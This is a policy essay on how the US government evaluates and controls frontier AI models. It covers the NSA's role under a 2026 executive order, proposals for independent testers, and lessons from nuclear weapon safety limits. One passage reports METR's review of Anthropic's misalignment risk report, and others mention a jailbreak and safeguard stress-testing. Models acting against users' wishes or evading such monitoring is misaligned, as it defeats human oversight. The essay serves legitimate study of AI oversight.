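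These conditions cover much of what worried Anthropic. If Claude is too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, a weapon that relied on it should fail the performance test, and the Pentagon would reach the company's conclusion under its own rules. The main difference is that the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but needs the vendor's agreement to change a contract term. The plain wording of the January strategy might even allow the Barrier Removal Board to waive parts of the directive, though there is no public evidence that it has tried.

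Meanwhile the Pentagon is building an organization to use such weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027, and that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7. The command needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't act. Its approved mission is to build uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply. If the updated directive is late, the command may choose its equipment and establish its practices before the rules are in place.

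### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is that the president and Congress, whom Americans elect, should decide how the military uses AI, rather than an unelected executive like Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". With ten suppliers, the armed forces could face ten different lists of forbidden uses, any of which might change with the next contract. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if another company refused to let the military use its AI to defend a particular ally.

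This argument fits Chauncey Starr's principle that technologists should measure a risk and others should decide whether to accept it. By that standard, Anthropic was justified in telling the Pentagon that Claude was unreliable, but less justified in insisting on the final decision. But the principle also requires decision-makers to take the measurement seriously, and a clause that permits every lawful use does not require anyone to respond to a warning about reliability.

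Anthropic replied that it never wanted a veto. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The company's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy a model that failed to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Some people with experience running the military took Anthropic's side, including former service secretaries, who filed supporting briefs. Anthropic's argument is strong when several companies sell similar models, but weaker when one company is far ahead, as some officials believed Anthropic was with Mythos, because refusing its terms then means going without the capability.

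"Lawful" is also not a fully settled standard. If Anthropic is right that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible under old laws, a promise to follow the law offers little protection until Congress changes the law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* likewise looks to Congress for the next steps. A lawful-use clause also does not address CNAS's warning that buyers can make a model look safer without making it safer.

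A statute on surveillance and autonomous weapons would meet the government's objection, because elected officials would write it and it would apply to every supplier equally. It would also protect the limits better than a directive could, because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute.

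## Executive Order 14409: the NSA as standard-setter, judge and user

On June 2, 2026, three days before he signed NSPM-11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which covers AI models that companies have not yet released. It puts the NSA director in charge of deciding how good at hacking a model must be to need special handling. The NSA also wants such models for its own work, and was reportedly already using Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks.

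### What section 3 orders

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for applying it. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency). They had to consult the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, both in the White House, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

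The departments must use the test to set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order then says the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the two White House officials, CISA's director and others from the Department of War. The Treasury and NIST are not on this second list.

The order doesn't make entirely clear what the director determines. Read strictly, the phrase refers to the threshold itself, but Defense One takes it to mean the decision on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. On the strict reading, the NSA sets the standard and the order doesn't specify who applies it. On Defense One's reading, the NSA applies a standard it helped to write.

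Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. It can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it, and help choose those partners, which are meant to include companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

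The 30-day period applies to releasing the model to trusted partners, not to the public. If a developer gives the government a model on October 1 and uses the whole period, partners can have it on October 31. The order sets no minimum wait between then and when the developer may sell it to everyone.

This threshold has different consequences from those in the company frameworks. OpenAI must add safeguards when a model reaches its High level for hacking, whereas the government may get early access to a model once it becomes a covered frontier model. Section 3 doesn't require safeguards against misuse or loss of control at that threshold, and it sets no higher level at which anyone must stop. It does subject the government's access to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and "use". A developer could perhaps rely on that last word to forbid the government from hacking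 anyone with a preview copy, but the order doesn't mention such a limit.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, so it does not change the government's other powers, such as export controls.

The label itself may not be voluntary. Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, as warning companies, "You can't decline the label." He is right that a company can't stop the NSA from testing a model already on sale, but the NSA would normally need the company's cooperation to test one before release.

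### A framework the public can't read

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the tests and thresholds are classified and that the White House would not publish the framework itself, although it is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. An official confirmed a meeting with industry for the next day but gave no details of the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

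The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On October 13, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished and that outsiders couldn't tell who had access to the framework, which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The last point affects Britain's AI Security Institute, whose tests depend on developers giving it access.

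Defense One reported in August that the White House had told developers the program leaves out open-weight models. This makes some sense, because a preview period does little to control a model that anyone will soon be able to download. But a capability the NSA considers dangerous could still reach the public a few months later through an open-weight model not reviewed under the program.

Because the threshold is secret, the argument about inverted thresholds is hard to test here. California's disclosure law lets outsiders notice when a company changes a danger threshold. But if the NSA raised its threshold because agencies wanted quicker access to a certain model, or lowered it to see more models early, the public record would not show the change.

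A threshold can be public without revealing how the NSA tests models. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have for decades stated encryption limits in bits, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She suggests a similar public screen for AI, based on computing power or on categories of ability such as automated hacking. A developer could then predict before training ended whether its model would face review. A screen based only on computing power would miss models that become much more capable through later training that uses little of it, so she would combine the screen with tests of what a model can do.

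### Five roles in one system

An evaluation system needs someone to set the standard, test the model, decide what the result means and oversee the process. The organization that uses the product normally has no role in at least some of these tasks, but the NSA has a role in most of them.

| Role | What the order provides | The NSA's part |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Three departments develop the test and threshold | Represents one of the three, and its director may have the final word |
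| Testing | Names only "the Federal Government" | Reportedly examines unreleased models |
| Deciding | The NSA's director makes the determination | Holds this role |
| Using the model | Gives the government early access without naming the users | Already uses Mythos and wants access to all models |
| Overseeing | Names no independent overseer and creates no appeal | Answers to its own inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees, as for its other work |

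The evidence on testing comes from VandeHei (2026). In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, he writes that the agency scrutinizes, and occasionally slows, unreleased models more than the public knows. He gives no source for this and doesn't name the models.

Combining these roles is not proof of bad judgment, and the United States has done something similar with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both built nuclear weapons and oversaw their safety. Unlike a company that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards, the NSA gains from finding that a model is over the threshold, because that finding gives it early access to the model. The usual fear that an evaluator with a stake in the result will hide a danger therefore doesn't fit this part of the process very well.

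The NSA's interests could distort the process in other ways. The agency might base the threshold on what is useful in an intrusion and pay less attention to whether models ignore their instructions, which section 3 doesn't require anyone to test. It might also prefer to keep a model away from other people for longer than their safety requires. Once the NSA has a model, the same officials may have to judge whether their own use of it is too dangerous, and the order gives them no threshold for that decision.

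### Protection, acquisition or both

Suppose the NSA runs a new model on the software in a common office router during the 30 days and finds 20 unknown flaws. If it tells the manufacturer, early access has protected everyone who owns the router. If it keeps five of the flaws for spying, it also gains five new ways into foreign networks. The model's score would be the same in both cases, so an outsider who saw only the score couldn't tell which had happened.

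The order's text mostly supports the protective reading. Trusted partners get early access in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Section 2 creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury in consultation with the NSA and others, to find flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. The White House launched it in July, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

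The evidence for acquisition comes mostly from outside the order. NSPM-11 directed defense and intelligence agencies to get the best models to their staff without delay. Jim Himes, the Democratic congressman who thought it would be "insane" to deny spy agencies early access, was speaking for himself and before the order existed when he described the purpose as getting the NSA "the most capable hacking tools", as Defense One reported in May. In August, discussing how the agency was carrying out the new White House directives, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said it wanted access to all the models and was "going to take advantage of that". In *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access*, Bennet (2026) interpreted the aim as acquiring the best AI faster. None of this shows that the NSA has used a preview copy in an operation, and Kosiba didn't disclose whether it had received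 one.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order directs agencies to assess how advanced models might serve both defensive and offensive operations. Section 3 mentions only "advanced cyber capabilities", so this description goes slightly beyond the order's wording. It is still a reasonable description of the test, because an agency that measures how well a model breaks into networks also learns how useful the model would be for offensive operations.

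The best recent evidence concerns codebreaking. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a Commerce Department testing center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but VandeHei reports that they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it. In early December, sooner than the companies had expected, the NSA publicly warned organizations to move to newer encryption and published guidelines for doing so.

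This is good evidence that the agency chose protection. It reads foreign communications and could have gained from keeping quiet, but it issued a warning that will make some of its own work harder. It's also a clear example of a dangerous capability leading to caution, since three companies reportedly paused research they wanted to continue.

But the NSA may want to keep the benefits of such research for itself. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that the agency is considering security clearances for the researchers and a "first look" at any codebreaking discoveries made with AI. A first look would let the NSA warn people before criminals learned of a weakness, or exploit the weakness before its targets could fix it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that with the NSA "you never know whether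 it is the sword or the shield calling the shots." The proposal may be impractical, because the companies employ many foreign researchers and other countries can do the same mathematics.

So early access seems to serve both purposes. A rule on how the NSA may use that access would separate them better than any statement of intent. For example, the framework could require the NSA to report to the clearinghouse every flaw it finds using a preview copy, and forbid it from using that copy in operations. The unpublished framework may contain such a rule, but nobody has reported one.

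### The June 12 shutdown

The Commerce Department, not the NSA, made the government's first major judgment about a dangerous model under the new policy. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the classified test could not have been ready by then. The order had given Commerce only a consulting role in designing that test, and Commerce relied on its separate power over exports of sensitive technology.

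De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days. She notes that banks, universities and health systems suddenly learned that the government could switch off a supplier without published criteria or a defined way to restore it.

The case suggests that governments seeking advantage do not always ignore danger, since officials acted on the reported jailbreak even though some NSA analysts lost a tool. But nobody has reported a new limit on what American agencies could do with Mythos. The case also doesn't show that the government will act when a model crosses a threshold, because officials were responding to a warning and the controls had no known connection to a measured level of ability.

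Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

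Adam Conner, who wrote the piece for the center, a liberal think tank, concludes from these events that the government now runs a de facto licensing system. In his view, OpenAI's agreement was hardly voluntary, because the company had just watched Anthropic lose its newest models. In July, CNBC's sources said that the administration had also begun to dictate which organizations could have the latest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. De Mooy counts roughly 100 approved organizations. A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves private companies' releases, but VandeHei wrote in December that it had "rejected or pulled back several models".

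Conner seems right about the effect. At least two leading developers couldn't release a model as they wished until the government was satisfied. "Licensing" may even be too generous a word, because license applicants can usually read the conditions and appeal a refusal. De Mooy wants fixed time limits, written reasons and an appeal to another authority. She also wants reviews to end in release by default, unless the government names a legal power for continuing them.

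Neither De Mooy nor Conner opposes review as such. De Mooy calls it reasonable in principle for models with advanced hacking abilities. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He worries that a president could use an unwritten system to reward friends and punish companies he dislikes, and Anthropic was already fighting this administration in court.

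### Why give the job to the NSA?

The simplest reason for giving the NSA this role is that few other agencies could fill it. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models and deal with a sudden encryption crisis. Its staff know how real intrusions work and which foreign networks resist them. They also know what rival governments can already do, so they can judge how much a new model would add.

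CISA and the Treasury, which share responsibility for the test with the NSA, are weaker. The Brennan Center reported in June that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA also had no Senate-confirmed leader. The Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little experience judging AI models. The NSA went through a leadership purge in 2025 but largely escaped steep cuts.

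The need for secrecy is a reasonable argument for having the NSA run the tests. A realistic test contains working attack methods that would help criminals if published. A tester with security clearance can use flaws and defenses the public doesn't know about, and can keep reusing them. Like other buyers, the NSA also has a reason to test thoroughly.

These arguments justify having the NSA write and run much of the test. They don't justify also giving its director the final decision, since another official with clearance could read the same results. They also don't justify hiding how many models the government has reviewed or how long the reviews took, which De Mooy would publish every year.

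### Assessors that the Pentagon pays

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo by the policy fellow Mingyan Liu, proposes dividing the NSA's roles. Liu objects that the agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch its mistakes. Wrongly designating a harmless model would delay its release, while failing to designate a dangerous one would allow its release without safeguards. Developers might also decline to join a voluntary program if they cannot examine the test or check that it treats every company alike.

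Her remedy is to have federally funded research and development centers do the testing. These are research institutions that the government pays for and outside organizations, usually nonprofits or universities, run. She names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
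- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

The agencies named in the order would still write the classified benchmark. A developer would then give a center access to its model. The center would test the model in an isolated environment and check whether its safeguards survive repeated attempts to get around them. It would keep full logs and report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it doesn't, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would read the report and make the final decision.

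Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists memo gives rough costs of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. At the memo's initial estimate of 15 to 30 evaluations a year, each would cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million once the program is running. The work would take 38 to 58 staff years annually, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Pentagon to buy from such centers.

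Liu argues that the centers have no stake in the result because AI companies don't fund them. That makes them independent of the seller but, like Booz Allen, not of the buyer. All four have sponsors among the agencies carrying out the order, and the National Science Foundation's master list names the NSA as the sponsor of the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these centers as "dependent on federal support" and says that they must have a long-term strategic relationship with their sponsor. The government also expects independent and objective advice from them. Dependence and objectivity are often compatible, as when an engineer helps the Air Force by telling it that a radar is faulty. But the NSA may be less willing to hear that its most useful new model is too dangerous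 to use.

FedRAMP, the program Liu cites as a precedent, has a similar limit. Outside assessors check the security of cloud services, and federal agencies then decide whether to accept the risk. The agency and the assessor both want the service to be secure, whereas an intelligence agency may want the ability that makes an AI model dangerous.

She concedes that the centers "are not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement, and she is probably right. A written report from another organization would make it harder for the NSA's director to change a result without leaving evidence. But the center couldn't publish that report or delay a model, so it would lack much of what makes an evaluator independent. Congress could easily strengthen the plan by requiring the center to send each report to the intelligence committees and the NSA at the same time. It could also exclude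 the center that the NSA sponsors.

### Three other evaluators

The Commerce Department already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 it had finished more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and ExecutiveGov reports that developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing such versions is a good way to elicit a model's capabilities, and CAISI, unlike the NSA, has no hacking operations of its own.

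CAISI's weakness is that the administration can easily overrule it. In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that in May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a description of the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Days after Trump signed the June order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes this as a pause while agencies implemented the order.

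The draft described in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) suggests that the administration had wanted spy agencies in the lead for some time. CAISI also had some Republican support. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and valued CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models. Those comparisons hint at another possible bias, since a department that promotes American business may be more willing to publish a Chinese company's failures. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the renamed center kept testing, although observers had expected it to turn from safety toward speeding up AI. Liu doubts that CAISI has the budget or staff to do the order's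 evaluations within 30 days.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, shows how Congress can protect an evaluator inside a military department. Congress created it in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The president appoints its director, and the Senate must confirm the choice. By law the director reports directly to the secretary, without other officials reviewing the findings first, and sends an annual report to Congress. A major weapons program can't move to full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic conditions.

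Despite those legal protections, Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader in a memorandum of May 28, 2025, and ended its contractor support. Press reports put its previous staff at 94, so he removed about half. He argued that much of its work was redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may have been redundant, since the armed services run their own tests. But 46 people can examine fewer programs, or examine each one less thoroughly, and their right to tell Congress about a problem is useful only if they have time to find it. The June order gives the office no role by name. The office mainly reviews large programs, so a small prototype such as the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE might never reach it.

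On October 20, 2026, METR, the group outside government that compared the companies' safety frameworks, published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report that deals with misalignment. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their users' wishes was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

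METR, an outside evaluator, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, rejected much of the reasoning behind it and published both opinions. The public doesn't have this kind of evidence for the NSA. Even Anthropic's public report left out some examples, and seeing them made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If, as METR reasons, limited ability is the main thing keeping the risk low, an agency that acquires much more capable models loses that protection and would need better evidence about safeguards than Anthropic had in July. METR can point this out but can't delay a model, and it saw the withheld examples only because Anthropic let it. It has no comparable access to the versions that agencies run on classified networks.

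## US nuclear weapons: safety limits where the product was the hazard

In 1968, during the arms race with the Soviet Union, the Pentagon adopted numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Weapon designers still work to essentially the same limits. The United States built these weapons for their destructive power, so their history shows that rivalry does not always lead a military to treat safeguards as defects.

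### One switch at Goldsboro

As a safeguard, crews kept the first bombs' nuclear material in a removable core, apart from the rest of the weapon, until shortly before use. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* counts five accidents in 1950 and more than 30 accidents and lesser incidents over the next decade. Because of the removable cores, these early accidents carried no risk of a nuclear explosion.

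In the late 1950s designers began sealing the nuclear material permanently inside the weapon. This made weapons quicker to use and safer for the people who handled them, but a crash now involved a complete bomb. Keeping the material separate had been a very reliable safeguard. The military gave it up partly for readiness and had to rely on switches instead.

In January 1961 a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. On one of them, the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a low-voltage switch set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion. On many weapons of the period, a loose wire carrying 28 volts could have turned such a switch on.

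Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, had already proposed better switches for missile warheads. These would close only when they sensed the forces of a real flight. The Army objected that an extra switch would make the warheads less reliable. The objection was reasonable, because any part that can block an accidental detonation can also fail and block an intended one.

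### What the 1968 limits require

Before 1968, a typical requirement limited the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a million, without specifying whether that meant per weapon, per year or per accident. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how this ambiguity worried Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy. If the limit applied to each weapon and the country had about 10,000 of them, the risk across the whole stockpile was 1 in 100, which nobody in authority could accept.

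Sandia's designers had intended a limit of one in a million for each weapon in an accident. Walske kept that limit for accidents and set a much stricter one for ordinary storage and handling, one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime. At that limit, 10,000 weapons have a combined lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000. These two limits are known as the Walske criteria, a name that often also covers a third limit, on one-point safety, from the same spring. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) reprints all three.

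| Limit | What it takes as given | What must not happen | Highest allowed chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point safety | The high explosive detonates at any one point | A nuclear yield above that of 4 pounds of TNT | 1 in a million |
| Accidents | A crash, fire or other abnormal event, before launch or arming | A premature nuclear detonation | 1 in a million per weapon in each accident |
| Normal conditions | Expected storage and operations, before launch or arming | A premature nuclear detonation | 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime |

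In a nuclear bomb, a shell of high explosive surrounds the plutonium core and has to squeeze it evenly to produce a full nuclear explosion. A bullet or a crash would probably set off the shell at one point, which would squeeze the core unevenly. The one-point safety limit requires that such a detonation almost never produce more than a trivial nuclear yield. The weapon's basic design must ensure this without relying on a separate safety device.

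The condition in this limit closed a loophole. Stevens recounts a case in which a detonation at one point had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a nuclear yield. An accident was unlikely to set off the explosive at that point, so if the chance of that was also 1 in 1,000, multiplying the two gave 1 in a million. Under the 1968 wording, designers have to assume that a detonation has happened at the most dangerous point, and can't count its low probability toward meeting the limit.

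The accident limit is also conditional, because it assumes an accident has happened and leaves out the chance of one. Thirty accidents, each involving one weapon that just met the limit, would carry about a 30 in a million chance of a nuclear explosion. If the Air Force flew more armed bombers and had twice as many crashes, the risk would double even though every weapon still met the limit.

According to a Department of Defense safety manual, the department sets the numerical safety limits and issues them in each weapon's "military characteristics", its written requirements. So a military buyer included a safeguard in its own requirements and expected the designers to meet it. This is strong evidence against the claim that such buyers inevitably come to see safeguards as defects.

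In the letter that set the Walske criteria, Walske wrote that he understood they would not increase development time or costs. This weakens the evidence, because the letter doesn't show that the Pentagon would have accepted a less powerful weapon in exchange for a safer one.

### Limits on accidents and limits on power

None of these numbers restricts how destructive a weapon may be. A warhead that could destroy a city and one a hundred times weaker face the same one-in-a-million limit in an accident. The Walske criteria also apply only before launch or arming, so they do not cover the intended nuclear explosion when a crew fires a weapon on a valid order.

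Khlaaf and Myers West make the same distinction for engineering in general. They write that safety-critical risk concerns failures in trying to achieve a system's purpose, "and not the intent itself."

The United States accepted some limits on the power of its nuclear arsenal, but through agreements with its rival rather than through its safety program, which never set a maximum yield for weapon designers. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed with the Soviet Union in 1974, capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, and later treaties cut the number of deployed warheads.

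A danger threshold for AI is more like a limit on a weapon's power than a limit on accidents, because it depends on what a model can do when it works well. The nuclear record therefore gives little reason to expect that a program seeking superiority would stop at such a threshold voluntarily. It suggests, however, that the program might accept strict limits on what its systems do by accident.

In the nuclear program, unlike in AI, "control" means preventing unauthorized use, for example with coded locks called permissive action links. For AI, such locks would be a misuse safeguard, and nuclear "safety" is closer to a control safeguard. Drell's panel was satisfied with the locks on Air Force bombs and missiles. Trident submarine crews, though, needed outside authority in 1990 to launch their missiles but no outside code, so nothing physically stopped a crew from launching without permission.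 The panel thought the Navy should reconsider this arrangement.

Chauncey Starr's proposed limits for civilian nuclear power are based on harm to the public. His upper bound of 100 deaths a year per million people is a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for each person. His design target was far lower, about 1 in 100 million as Khlaaf and Myers West quote it (though their conversion to deaths per million implies a risk ten times higher). To meet a limit like Starr's, an operator has to count how often accidents happen and how many people they kill, neither of which the Walske criteria require.

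The Pentagon had tried something similar in the 1950s. One study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It therefore proposed a maximum chance of 1 in 100,000 a year for a hydrogen bomb explosion and 1 in 125 a year for a smaller atomic one. It is hard to believe that voters would have agreed to an accidental atomic explosion about every 125 years.

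### How engineers reached one in a million

Engineers could not stage a million bomber crashes to check whether a bomb met the limit, and there had been too few real accidents for useful statistics. Sandia's new safety department therefore studied how parts behave in fires and crashes. Weaver reports that the results shocked even the safety engineers. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could end up touching.

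Sandia's solution was Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS). A barrier isolates the parts needed for detonation from stray electricity, and the only ways through it are switches called strong links. In the version Drell and colleagues describe, one strong link needs a coded input from the operator and the other needs the motion of a proper flight. Engineers choose a code pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to reproduce. According to Weaver, the switch locks permanently if it receives a wrong pattern.

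A fire might eventually destroy the barrier and the strong links, so the designers included a weak link, a part that the bomb needs to detonate but that fails at a lower temperature. By the time the fire breaks through the barrier, the bomb should no longer work.

Tests showed that each strong link failed to isolate the warhead less than once in 1,000 times. If two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than one in a million. If the same blow can break both, the risk may be much closer to one in 1,000. The Drell panel accepted this approach but warned that nobody could confirm such small probabilities for every possible accident.

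ENDS reached the stockpile in 1977, nine years after Walske's letter. In 1990 only 52% of US weapons had it, and the rest did not meet the 1968 criteria. The worst case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert. From 1974 on, people repeatedly warned that a fire on the plane might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert bombers in June 1990, after the concern became public.

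The panel's full report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), says the delay occurred because the improvement program had a limited budget and put new weapons ahead of repairs to old ones. A numerical limit in the requirements therefore worked fairly well for new designs but did little about thousands of weapons the military already had and wanted to keep.

### Why the W88 has conventional explosive

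The W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile, is the clearest case where designers chose performance over safety. They used conventional high explosive instead of insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. Conventional explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs 1,200 to 1,300. A detonation of either kind would scatter plutonium even without a nuclear yield, and could contaminate about 100 square kilometers.

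Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it. According to Drell and colleagues, using it in the W88 would have meant accepting one of three losses:

- a modest cut in the yield of each warhead
- a cut of perhaps 10% in the missile's range
- seven warheads on each missile instead of eight

In 1983 officials chose conventional explosive, mainly so that the missile could carry all eight warheads to its maximum range. They also judged that the safety gain from the alternative would be insignificant, because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. That argument was reasonable at the time, since a missile on a submarine isn't exposed to runway fires as a bomb on a plane is.

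The missile's layout made the choice riskier. To save space, the warheads sit in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, which burns a propellant that can detonate. The panel feared that if someone dropped a missile while loading it, the motor might explode and drive fragments into the warheads. Several fragments could strike a warhead at once and set off its explosive at more than one point, a case that the one-point limit doesn't cover. A safer propellant in that stage would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4%.

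The panel found that the data were too poor for a credible analysis of the W88's safety, and it did not conclude that the warhead was unsafe. It also found that new three-dimensional computer models had shown a higher risk of accidental detonation for some US warheads than previously believed. Production of the W88 had stopped because the plant that made its plutonium cores had shut down, so the panel asked for an urgent review of whether to use the pause to redesign the missile with a safer propellant, insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant core.

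Later studies disagreed less about how the change would affect military operations than about whether it was worth the money. Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety*, found that safer missiles and warheads would have only minor effects on operations, especially if arms control reduced the number of warheads on each missile, but would require several billion dollars and a few nuclear tests. *Notes on Trident Nuclear Weapons Safety*, from CISAC, a research center at Stanford, estimated that a worst-case plutonium release at the Trident base in Georgia would eventually cause between 5 and 3,300 cancer deaths, a range wide enough for either side to claim support.

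Harvey thought the politics had changed more than the physics. In a Stanford University News Service release, he and Michalowski argued that the Trident program could have survived a major accident at the height of the Cold War but "today, it very likely would not." The government still kept the design. The US stopped nuclear testing in 1992, which made a new warhead harder to justify. Los Alamos National Laboratory and its partners have since finished a long upgrade of the W88 that replaced its aging conventional explosive with new conventional explosive.

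No numerical limit prevented the 1983 decision. The 1968 limits concerned nuclear yield, and there was still no numerical limit on scattering plutonium in 1990. The Pentagon and the Energy Department had agreed in 1983 to use insensitive explosive in new weapons unless operational requirements ruled it out, and officials decided that those requirements ruled it out for the W88. Department of Defense policy had a similar exception, requiring advanced safety technology only where it was "consistent with cost and operational feasibility". The safeguard with an exception for military need was set aside when it would have reduced the range of the Navy's missile, while the strict numerical limit survived, at least for new weapons. But Walske had expected his limits to require no trade-offs, so the difference may have come as much from what each safeguard required the military to give up as from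 its wording.

### Who judged the weapons safe?

The Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated it. Critics thought that an agency eager for new reactors would be too lenient about their safety. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and gave the regulation of civilian nuclear power to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress did not create a separate regulator for nuclear weapons. Weapons work went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

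Weapons had a different check, known as dual-agency judgment. The civilian agency built the weapons, the armed services used them, and both had to agree on safety rules. From about 1960, a study group reviewed each weapon system. The service that used the weapon chaired the group, but the civilian agency had a vote and could record its dissent. According to a 1975 paper that Stevens co-wrote and reprinted in his history, civilian members were responsible for major changes, including extra protection for the launch circuits of submarine missiles.

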